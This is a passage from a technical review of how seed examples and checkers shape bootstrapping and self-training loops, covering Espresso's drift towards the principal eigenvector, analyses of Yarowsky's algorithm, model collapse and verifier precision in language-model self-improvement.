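Suppose "cat" is the only seed. In the first round, it gives "feed the X" and "a wild X" a score of 1 each. "Cat" gets both points back, while "dog" and "jaguar" get one each. In the second round, "jaguar" passes its point to the two car patterns, which give "Ford" and "BMW" their first scores. The table lists the scores in the order cat, dog, jaguar, Ford, BMW and leaves out the rescaling, which does not affect the ranking.

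| Round | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 5, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 20, 9, 29, 18, 18 | 9, 5, 6, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 78, 29, 179, 130, 130 | 29, 14, 35, 20, 20 |
| 5 | 364, 107, 1135, 878, 878 | 107, 43, 214, 150, 150 |

When the seed is "cat", "jaguar" takes the lead in round three, and both car makes outrank "cat" by round four. When the seed is "dog", "jaguar" takes the lead in round four. The car makes also pass "dog" in that round, and they pass "cat" in round five. The car terms overtake the animals because they share more patterns with one another than the animals do, so a score that reaches any of them grows faster. "Jaguar" is the only link between the two groups. If "a wild X" had not matched it, "cat" and "dog" would have scored 2 and 1, then 5 and 3, then 13 and 8, and the car makes would have stayed at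 zero in every round.

### Why the seed drops out

The general result follows from the eigenvectors of *A*. An eigenvector is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when multiplied by *A*, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which the scores grow. Because *A* is symmetric, any starting scores **i**₀ are a weighted sum of its eigenvectors **v**₁, **v**₂ and so on, with weights *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. After *n* rounds, the scores are

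$$A^n\mathbf i_0=\lambda_1^n\Big[c_1\mathbf v_1+\sum_{k\ge 2}c_k\Big(\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1}\Big)^n\mathbf v_k\Big]$$

If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, every fraction in the sum is below one and shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, leaving only the principal eigenvector **v**₁. The seed affects *c*₁, but *c*₁ multiplies all the scores equally, so it cannot change their order. When chains of shared patterns connect all the terms and no entry of *A* is negative, *c*₁ is never zero for a seed term. Komachi and colleagues conclude that the program then ends with the same ranking whatever its seeds.

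In the example, the two largest eigenvalues are about 6.47 and 2.74. Relative to the principal eigenvector, the slowest-fading part of the seed's influence shrinks to 42 percent of its previous size in each round, and to about 1.4 percent of its original size after five rounds. With "jaguar" set to 1, the scores approach 0.81 for each car make, 0.23 for "cat" and 0.04 for "dog".

Komachi and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as HITS, Jon Kleinberg's method of ranking web pages by their links. HITS has a similar problem called topic drift, in which pages on the dominant topic rank high whatever the user searched for.

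The choice of seed therefore matters most in a short run. After one round, "jaguar" is on the list that started from "cat" but not on the one that started from "dog". After many rounds the two rankings are identical, with cars at the top. An experimenter who measured only the spread across seed sets would see sensitivity fall to zero and miss that the program had drifted from its target. Low seed sensitivity is a good sign only if accuracy on held-out trusted examples is also high.

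### Keeping weight on the seed

Komachi and colleagues tested this on 394 occurrences of the word "bank", which had ten senses in their data. For each test occurrence, they ran the loop with that occurrence as the only seed. They then predicted the most common sense among the human-labelled occurrences with the highest final scores. If the final scores no longer depend on the seed, every test occurrence gets the same answer. This happened after nine rounds of simplified Espresso, which gave every occurrence the most frequent sense, the bank of a river.

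In practice, bootstrapping programs usually carry forward only their best candidates. Komachi and colleagues added such a filter, which kept the top 100 occurrences and 20 patterns at first, then 100 more occurrences and one more pattern in each later round. The filter slowed the drift but did not stop it. Accuracy began to fall after the seventh round, as the program assigned the most frequent sense to more occurrences. Stopping at the seventh round gave good results, but finding the best round required knowing the correct answers.

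They proposed two methods that keep more weight on the seed. The von Neumann kernel adds up the scores from all rounds and gives later rounds less weight:

$$K_\beta=A+\beta A^2+\beta^2A^3+\cdots=A(I-\beta A)^{-1}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and β must be smaller than 1/λ₁ (about 0.155 in the cat example), or the sum grows without limit. Direct links to the seed count in full, and longer chains of links count for less. The method still drifts if β is too high. With β = 0.05, "cat" scores 2.36, "jaguar" 1.36, "dog" 1.18, and each car make 0.17. With β = 0.15, "jaguar" scores 22.3 and the car makes 16.7, compared with 8.2 for "cat".

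The regularised Laplacian also reduces the influence of terms with many links. It replaces *A* with the negative of *L* = *D* − *A*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of *A*:

$$R_\beta=I-\beta L+\beta^2L^2-\cdots=(I+\beta L)^{-1}$$

The subtraction puts a negative weight on each term's link to itself, and the weight is larger for terms that share patterns with many others. "Jaguar" has five such links to other terms, "cat" has two and "dog" has one. With β = 1, the inverse gives scores of 0.45 for "cat", 0.23 for "dog", 0.14 for "jaguar" and 0.09 for each car make. With β = 10, the scores are closer together, but the order is the same.

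The table gives the percentage of occurrences that each method labelled correctly. For "bank", it separates the most frequent sense from the other nine. The last column covers all the nouns in Senseval-3, a standard test of word senses.

| Method | "bank", most frequent sense | "bank", other senses | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most frequent sense | 100.0 | 0.0 | 54.5 |
| Simplified Espresso | 100.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
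| With filter, run to the end | 100.0 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| With filter, stopped at the best round | 94.4 | 67.4 | 66.5 |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Regularised Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 |

The two kernels did about as well as the filtered loop at its best round. They require choosing a value for β instead of a round. The von Neumann kernel was very sensitive to this value, while the Laplacian's accuracy was stable over a wide range.

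Simplified Espresso scored ten points below the rule of always choosing the most frequent sense, so the ranking it converges to need not match the most frequent sense. Komachi and colleagues attribute this to how they weighted the links between patterns and occurrences.

### Language models trained on their own text

A similar result holds for chains of learners. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who each acquire a language from the previous learner's output. A Bayesian learner combines what it hears with a prior, meaning the probability that it gave each language beforehand. Suppose that each learner chooses a language *h* at random, in proportion to its probability given the data *d*. If the languages in one generation follow the prior *p*(*h*), so do those in the next:

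$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

The chain converges to the prior from any starting language, as long as any language can eventually lead to any other. As in the cat example, this happens because each generation multiplies the probabilities by the same matrix, and here the prior is that matrix's principal eigenvector. The result depends on learners choosing a language at random. If they always pick the most probable one, the chain can end elsewhere.

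Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for this behaviour in language models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, repeating the process for ten generations. One set of runs began with ordinary human text and another with very regular text generated from an artificial grammar, with five random seeds for each. In every generation, they measured how closely differences in grammatical form between sentences tracked differences in meaning. A higher score means a more systematic language.

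The human text started with a score of 0.41 and the regular text with 0.52. Both scores rose until the third generation, to 0.47 and 0.54, and then fell to 0.31 and 0.33 by the tenth. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 at the start to 0.02. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model converging to its own prior regardless of the seed text.

The evidence for that reading is limited, because two collections of text can have the same score and still differ in subject and vocabulary. Guo and colleagues also compared only two kinds of starting text. They describe the link to Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, since nobody has shown when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian sampling.

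Filtering could still change the end point. When a larger model rated the passages and only the best 70 percent went into training, the score after ten generations was 0.48. Keeping a random 70 percent gave 0.33, about the same as no filter, so the improvement came from the larger model's choices. A biased model could also move the end point in the wrong direction.

### Bootstrapping as the search for a low point

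The mathematical work on Yarowsky's algorithm gives a different account, in which the seeds can have a lasting effect. Abney showed that several variants of the algorithm steadily reduce a single number, the objective. For each example *x*, let φₓ be its current labelling, with all the probability on one label if the example has one and equal probability on every label if not. Let πₓ be the classifier's prediction. The objective is

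$$H=\sum_x\sum_j\phi_x(j)\log\frac{1}{\pi_x(j)}$$

With two senses, an unlabelled sentence adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the objective. A labelled sentence adds only 0.11 if the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.9, even if the label is wrong. The objective measures how confidently the classifier agrees with the current labels, and the program itself produced all of those labels except the seeds.

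Each round first trains the classifier to bring its predictions closer to the labels, then relabels each example with the label to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. Training can raise the objective for examples that have no label yet, but Abney proved that relabelling then lowers it by more. The objective therefore falls in every round until neither step can reduce it.

Abney had to change the algorithm to prove this. In the modified version, a labeled example must stay labeled, though its label can change, and the confidence threshold must be as low as possible. Abney could not prove the same result for Yarowsky's original decision lists.

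For variants closer to the original, Abney used a related objective, *K*, that compares each example's label with the prediction of each of its features. *K* can reach zero only if seeds linked by shared features, directly or through other examples, all have the same label. If the seeds cover only one sense of "drug" and shared features link all the sentences, the program could bring *K* to zero by giving every sentence that sense, so a *K* of zero is not evidence that the labels are right.

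Haffari and Sarkar (2012), in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm*, found an error in one of Abney's proofs. The algorithm chooses the label with the highest average score across an example's features, but *K* is lowest for the label with the highest product. These labels can differ. For example, if three features give sense A probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, the average favours A, while the product favours sense B. Haffari and Sarkar repaired the argument with an objective based on squared differences.

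They also described the problem as a graph that links each example to its features. If the seeds keep their labels permanently and every other node can hold a probability between 0 and 1, the objective has no local minimum that is not also the global minimum. At that minimum, each non-seed node equals the average of its neighbours. The order in which the program labels the examples does not affect this result.

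In the cat example, "cat" is fixed as an animal and "Ford" as a car. Averaging then gives "dog" a probability of 1 of being an animal, "jaguar" 1/3 and "BMW" 1/6, and more rounds do not change these numbers. If the animal seed is "jaguar" instead, "BMW" gets 1/2, so the final result still depends on the choice of seed. The car seed is also essential, because every term would end up as an animal if "cat" were the only fixed label.

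Because Yarowsky's algorithm assigns definite labels, its objective can have several local minima, and the program may settle in one that is not the lowest. One version that Haffari and Sarkar analysed gives each node the most common label among its neighbours. This reduces the number of links between differently labelled nodes until no single label change would reduce that number further. The seeds determine where the search starts and which labels stay fixed, so different seeds can lead to different final labellings.

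Whitney and Sarkar provide some evidence that early choices can trap a program. In their main test, programs sorted names in *New York Times* text into people, places and organisations, starting from seven seed rules. The ordinary Yarowsky algorithm reached 81.2 percent accuracy. A "cautious" version, which began with the five best new rules for each label and allowed five more in each round, reached 91.1 percent from the same seeds. Their own best method reached 78.6 percent in its ordinary form and 92.5 percent in its cautious form.

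They suggest that the ordinary version makes an early mistake and gets stuck at a local minimum, but they did not test this directly. Caution raised the Yarowsky algorithm's accuracy from 62.9 to 78.6 percent on the two senses of "sentence", but lowered it from 55.7 to 54.4 percent on "drug". On "land", most of the algorithms gave every example the same sense.

A lower objective does not guarantee better labels either. Whitney and Sarkar used their graph method to minimise the objective directly and scored 80.4 percent on the names. Adding caution raised the score to 90.2 percent, even though the cautious version did not clearly minimise the objective.

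### When each account applies

The eigenvector result applies to loops that carry all their scores into the next round, use the same linear update every time and never restore the seeds. The terms must also be connected, and the loop must run long enough. If any of these conditions fails, the seeds can keep their influence. If the terms form separate groups, the seeds determine which group the loop explores. If the seeds keep their labels and compete with seeds for other categories, they affect the result however long the loop runs.

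The objective account suits programs that assign definite labels and hold the seeds fixed. Most practical systems fall between the two accounts. Yarowsky's original program used definite labels and a confidence threshold but let later rules outrank the seed words, so neither account fully covers it. The filtered version of Espresso also made definite selections, yet it drifted towards the most frequent sense.

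Both accounts predict that different seeds will give different results early on. Over a long run, the eigenvector account predicts that the results will become alike, while the objective account allows them to stay different. McIntosh and Curran's lists do not show which account is right. BASILISK's lists from different seed sets overlapped about twice as much over 500 words as over 100, which could be a sign of convergence, but longer lists drawn from a limited vocabulary overlap more anyway, and WMEB's overlap hardly rose. A better test would compare lists of the same length after different numbers of rounds, using a program that can drop words as well as add them.

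Neither account covers a loop that receives new human information in every round. *STaR*, for instance, uses an answer key to reject wrong answers, however confident the model has become.

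## How starting accuracy and the checker decide whether the loop improves

A checker with outside information can stop a loop from drifting towards the model's own habits. But it can only choose among answers the model produces, so the result also depends on how often the model is right at the start. This starting accuracy, *p*, depends on the seed set, the model's earlier training and the difficulty of the tasks. Most of the experiments below change *p* by changing the model or the tasks, so they show how starting accuracy affects the result, but not how much a new seed set would change *p*.

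### Voting and filtering

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times, and the more common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

If a model's single answers are correct with probability *p* = 0.6, the vote is correct about 73 percent of the time. If *p* = 0.4, the vote is correct about 27 percent of the time. If training then made each model's single answers as accurate as its vote, a second round would take the stronger model to 94 percent and the weaker one to 6 percent. Two seed sets would therefore lead to opposite results if one left the model slightly above 50 percent accuracy and the other left it slightly below.

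Voting helps less when questions differ in difficulty. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent on the other half also averages 60 percent. Voting raises the first half to 98 percent but lowers the second to 27, so the average rises only to 62. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

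A checker that judges each answer separately works differently. Let *t* be the share of right answers that it accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The precision of the kept examples, meaning the share of them that are right, is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The table gives this precision for a checker that accepts 90 percent of right answers.

| Starting accuracy | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.3 |
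|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 96% | 69% | 43% |
| 60% | 99% | 93% | 82% |

The checker multiplies the odds that an example is right by *t*/*f*. Whenever *t* exceeds *f*, the kept examples are more accurate than the model that wrote them, so low starting accuracy does not cause the loop to make the model worse, as it does with a vote. It still leaves many more errors in the training data. With *f* = 0.1, 31 percent of the kept examples are wrong when the model starts at 20 percent accuracy, compared with 7 percent when it starts at 60 percent.

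The same condition appears when the checker's verdict serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how accuracy on one question changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here τ is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Accuracy rises if *t* is larger than *f* and falls if *t* is smaller. The size of the difference affects only how fast accuracy changes. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as the equation predicts, changing direction at *t* = *f*.

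Starting accuracy also affects how fast the loop improves. With a perfect checker, progress under the equation is about 12 times slower at 5 percent accuracy than at 50 percent.

Weak but informative checkers seem to meet the condition in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested program-writing models with test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of faulty programs did not grow in any of the three model families, but it shrank in only one, although the equation predicts that it should eventually reach zero in all of them. A model can also check its own answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model's verdicts on its own solutions were better than chance, and verdicts backed by a larger majority of repeated checks were more accurate.

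The values of *t* and *f* can change during a run, because the checker judges different answers as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, describes a checker without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers (*f* = 0.32) but only 17 percent of a stronger model's (*f* = 0.83). The checker also rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions (*t* = 0.51), compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. If *t* = 0.51 and *f* = 0.83 held for the same questions, training would lower accuracy on them. The review gives the two figures separately, so it is unclear whether they ever occur together.

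### Why a moderate start is safest

An exact answer key accepts no wrong answers, but starting accuracy still determines how many examples it accepts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, built a theory on this. If a model answers *n* questions once each with accuracy *x*, about *nx* answers pass, and the next model trains on those. Better models therefore get more training data. Leaving out some small corrections, Liu and colleagues prove that the next model's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

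$$F(x)=1-\frac{k}{\sqrt{x}}$$

where *k* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This guarantee rises from round to round only if the starting accuracy lies between the two points where *F*(*x*) = *x*. With *k* = 0.3, that means a start between about 11 and 62 percent. With 2.25 times as many questions, *k* falls to 0.2 and the range widens to between 4 and 77 percent. From a start of 30 percent, the guaranteed accuracy would then be 63, 75 and 77 percent after one, two and three rounds, with almost no further gain. If *k* is above about 0.385, no starting accuracy gives a rising guarantee.

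The theory sets a lower limit, so a loop that starts outside the range may still improve. Also, *k* depends on quantities that nobody can measure for a real language model. The theory predicts that a middle range exists and that more questions widen it, but it can't be used to locate the range for a particular model.

Liu and colleagues tested this first on finding shortest paths in artificial graphs. They varied the task's difficulty so that the same one-billion-parameter model started at between 6 and 78 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell over the rounds on the easiest versions, and it was unstable and sometimes collapsed on the hardest.

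They then trained six models for three rounds on each of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and an easy selection from DeepMind Mathematics. The table gives starting accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K, start | Change | DeepMind Mathematics, start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 | −0.3 | 18.9 | +17.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 | −0.5 | 37.0 | +17.4 |
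| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 | +3.2 | 55.9 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | +2.1 | 74.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 | +3.2 | 85.1 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | +5.2 | 97.9 | −1.2 |

Within each set of problems, a higher starting accuracy comes from a different and usually larger model, so the columns alone do not isolate the effect of starting accuracy. The rows are more informative because they compare the same model on both sets. The smallest Llama model made no progress from 3.0 percent but gained 17.2 points from 18.9 percent. The largest Qwen model gained from 38.6 percent but lost a little from 97.9 percent, where it had almost no room to improve. Starting accuracy does not predict the size of the gain, though. A start of 18.1 percent on one set led to a gain of 2.1 points, while a start of 18.9 percent on the other led to a gain of 17.2 points.

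The number of questions per round can determine whether a loop improves from a given starting accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 27.5 to 23.5 percent when each round used 600 questions. It rose by 0.6 points with 1,200 questions and by 3.2 points with 2,400. Sampling up to 16 answers instead of one for each of the 2,400 questions increased the gain to 5.3 points.

When a loop moves on to harder tasks in each round, its starting accuracy changes too. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured this on a task about the longest run of repeated items in a sequence, with longer sequences in each round. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 87.1 to 54.9 percent when the model labelled the new sequences directly, but stayed above 96 percent when the program composed each label from smaller parts and filtered the results. For Bash, a language for computer commands, the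 accuracy of the composed labels fell from 90.6 to 80.6 percent over three rounds.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

Label-free reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads on a single question. If the majority answer has probability *m*, fully optimising against one vote changes that probability to

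$$m'=\frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta}+1-m}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor each time. Actual training takes a smaller step, but the direction is the same. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its first answer. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

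Training on many problems at once can fail in another way. With a majority-vote reward, the same model stayed stable for 600 updates on 32 or 128 problems. On 512 or more, its attempts increasingly agreed with each other, but fewer of the rewarded answers were correct. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this by the parameters that problems share. Some parameters shift every answer in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number. These receive a training signal from all the problems, while each problem's own parameters receive only a small share of the signal. Adding problems therefore slows the learning of individual answers and gives the common shift more time to grow.

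In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers and the program takes a vote of three. If *q* is the probability of the preferred answer, the average push towards that answer is

$$F(q)=q(1-q)(2q-1)$$

The push is strongest, at about 0.096, when *q* is 0.79. Below that value, a small common shift tends to grow. Above it, the shift fades. Ding's simulations put the number of problems at which collapse begins at roughly

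$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\left[0.096/F(q)\right]}$$

where λ measures how strongly the problems share parameters. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 problems for a model that starts 62 percent sure of its answers and about 4,500 for one that starts 73 percent sure. Above 79 percent, the simulated model never collapsed. The transition is sharp: the probability of collapse went from near zero to near one as the number of problems increased by a factor of a few.

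Confidence prevented collapse in these simulations, but it did not correct mistakes. The first majority answer was right on 80 percent of the problems. Accuracy stayed close to that level below the critical number, but above that number every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. A seed set that made a model confidently wrong would protect it from this kind of collapse while preserving its errors.

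The formula works less well for real networks. Ding trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits, first briefly with correct labels and then by majority vote. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, which supports the explanation. But Ding also made forecasts from the networks before the majority-vote stage, and these were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

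Training on wrong majority votes does not always lower accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training increased the model's confidence in those wrong answers, but its scores on two mathematics competitions also rose. They suggest that such a small training set changes the model only locally. Low accuracy on the training problems is therefore a clear sign of trouble on those problems, but weaker evidence that the model will get worse overall.

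### Retraining moves towards the checker

A fixed outside checker can eventually matter more than the starting model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, which estimates the coefficients θ* that relate inputs to outputs. A small set of real data gives a first estimate. The program then generates artificial data from that estimate, a checker rejects data that seem implausible, and the program computes a new estimate from the rest.

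The checker has its own idea of the right coefficients, θ<sub>c</sub>, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if the output is close enough to what θ<sub>c</sub> predicts. They prove that the estimate after *k* rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise}$$

with ρ between 0 and 1. The starting estimate appears only in the first term on the right, which shrinks by the same factor in every round. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round, the noise vanishes too and the estimate converges to θ<sub>c</sub>. A stricter checker makes this happen faster but does not change the end point.

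Yi and colleagues describe three cases. If the checker is unbiased, meaning that it is centred on the truth, the estimate keeps improving. If the checker is mildly biased, the estimate improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. If the checker is strongly biased, the estimate ends up worse than it began.

Whether a bias counts as mild or strong depends on the starting estimate. In this invented example, the true value is 10, the checker's centre is 11, and the estimate moves a fifth of the remaining way to that centre in each round.

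| Round | Poor seed data | Good seed data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

When the loop starts from the poor seed set, the error falls from 4 to almost zero by the seventh round, then rises to nearly 1. When it starts from the good seed set, every round makes the estimate worse. The two results differ by 4.3 at first but by only about 0.05 after 20 rounds, so seed sensitivity nearly disappears, as in the cat example, but the error remains.

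The seed data can have a more lasting effect in generative models. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own best images. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the first 500 images, which limited the variety of digits the generator could produce, and partly to a checker that rejected unusual digits.

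That checker had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop as a whole used many more human examples than the 500 the generator started from. With checkers trained on fewer real images, quality levelled off early or declined.

The starting model also has a lasting influence if it acts as its own checker. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, compare a model's ordinary answers with the answers it selects after scoring several attempts. They assume that the difference between the two drives learning and that training reduces it. If both kinds of answer improve in proportion to the remaining gap, at rates α and β, the total improvement is

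$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\times\text{starting gap}$$

when the gap closes completely. A model whose selected answers are barely better than its ordinary ones will soon stop improving. Progress in their experiments followed the predicted exponential curve. They measured quality by the model's certainty about its answers, however, so the curve could also describe a model that was becoming surer of its mistakes.

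### Changing only the checker

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several checkers over five rounds. A four-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems and trained on the solutions that passed. The strictest checker required the right answer, recalculated the arithmetic, looked for contradictions between steps and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. The model never trained on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so its score there measures transfer.

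| Checker | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K after five rounds | MATH-500 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Majority vote | 47,561 | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Answer key | 46,836 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Answer key and reasoning steps | 30,983 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

Without a checker, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 82.1 percent in the first round and then fell in every later one. The vote and the answer key gave similar results, as expected for a model that already solved about 80 percent of the problems, and both scored highest in the third round. Only the check on reasoning steps produced gains in all five rounds.

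This check rejected 34 percent of the solutions with right answers. An answer key may therefore be exact about answers and still have a high *f* for reasoning, which is the weakness of *STaR* described earlier. Some of the rejected solutions may have been sound, though, because the search for contradictions used simple text matching.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The run without a checker trained on far fewer solutions, which may explain part of its decline. Zhang does not report repeated training runs. The tests also cut off answers after 2,048 tokens, so some of the gains may come from the model learning to finish sooner. The difference between 41.4 and 51.2 on MATH-500 is probably too large to be test noise, but the gap between the vote and the answer key may be noise.

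*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict checker with a lenient one while keeping the amount of data fixed. The model wrote complete video games from short descriptions, starting from 111 human-approved projects that stayed in the training data throughout. The strict checker accepted a game only if it launched without errors. The lenient checker only opened and closed the project, and it accepted 887 of 888 games, though only 73 of those could launch cleanly. In the notation used above, the lenient checker had *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.999, so it provided almost no information.

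Before self-training, 8.8 percent of the model's games launched cleanly when they were of kinds it had not trained on. One round with 67 games that passed the strict checker raised this rate to 13.6 percent. A round with 67 games that passed the lenient checker, 54 of them broken, left it at 8.6 percent. Adding copies of 67 human-approved games instead lowered the rate to 5.6 percent, so the gain with the strict checker did not come simply from having more examples.

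In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured how much precision matters. They trained a smaller model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, varying the share that passed every test, and averaged the results over 23 random seeds.

| Share of correct solutions | Gain on new problems, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

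Zhou and colleagues measured the gain over one round on one kind of task and found it almost exactly proportional to precision. If the same held elsewhere, a checker with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 would deliver about 69 percent of the possible gain from a starting accuracy of 20 percent, and 93 percent from a starting accuracy of 60 percent. The possible gain would also depend on the starting accuracy.

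Rejecting right answers did much less damage than accepting wrong ones. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem and replacing them with other correct ones changed the result by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training examples with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.6 points. A checker that accepts no wrong answers has 100 percent precision however many right answers it rejects, but the more it rejects, the more solutions the model has to write to fill the training set.

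The balance of harm between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances changed in reinforcement learning, where a rejected answer lowers the reward instead of dropping out of the data. When the checker wrongly rejected a quarter of correct solutions, 61% of the model's attempts during training were actually correct, compared with 70% under an accurate checker. On new problems, wrong rejections also appeared to do more harm than wrong acceptances, but the difference was within the margin of error. A checker tuned to be strict for filtering may therefore be a poor source of rewards.

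### Whether a perfect checker removes the limit

A perfect checker keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it can't supply right answers that the model never produces. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, accuracy that starts at zero on a question stays at zero, even with a perfect checker (*t* = 1 and *f* = 0). The equation treats each question separately, but in a real model, training on other questions may make a first correct answer possible.

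In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested the limit using an exact checker and no stronger model. The task was to find a short program that converts one text string to another, such as a full name to initials. A language model saw two examples of each conversion and wrote several candidate programs. An interpreter ran the programs and compared their output with further examples. In each round, the model trained on those of its programs that worked on all the further examples.

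Strozzi ran two rounds of training in each of four independent runs and measured the share of 200 tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts. On the easier tasks, this share rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

Giving both models more attempts showed what had changed. The table compares the starting model with one trained model, in percent of tasks solved.

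| Tasks and attempts | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 attempts | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier, 64 attempts | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder, 8 attempts | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder, 64 attempts | 57.5 | 52.5 |

With 64 attempts, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four runs. Self-training had raised the probability of programs the model could already write and lowered that of rarer ones. In this case, the perfect checker did not remove the limit set by the starting model. The evidence covers one model, one kind of task and two rounds. Strozzi notes that longer reinforcement learning that encourages exploration has reportedly solved problems the starting model could not.

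Zhou and colleagues' three rounds raised the share of games that launched cleanly by 4.8, 17.3 and 11.3 points, so the gains did not shrink steadily. With 32 attempts per task, the starting model produced a working game for 21 of 25 new tasks, and the trained model did so for all 25. The starting model could also solve the four tasks it had missed, but it needed 25 to 35 times as many attempts as the trained model. Although this loop had much more room to improve than Strozzi's, it may still have been making rare successes common.

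A seed set matters most to such a loop when it makes a missing kind of solution frequent enough to sample. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, eight attempts have a 0.08 percent chance of producing anything for the checker to keep. A different seed set that raised the success rate to one in 100 would raise that chance to 7.7 percent.

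## What seed examples teach a language model

A worked example has a subject, a level of difficulty, a right or wrong answer, a format, and a way of working, such as checking a result before moving on. Swapping one seed set for another usually changes all of these properties at once, so a difference in results does not show which property caused it. To find out, researchers have to change one property, hold the others fixed and rerun the self-training loop. A few experiments with language models come close to this.

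### Checking and backtracking

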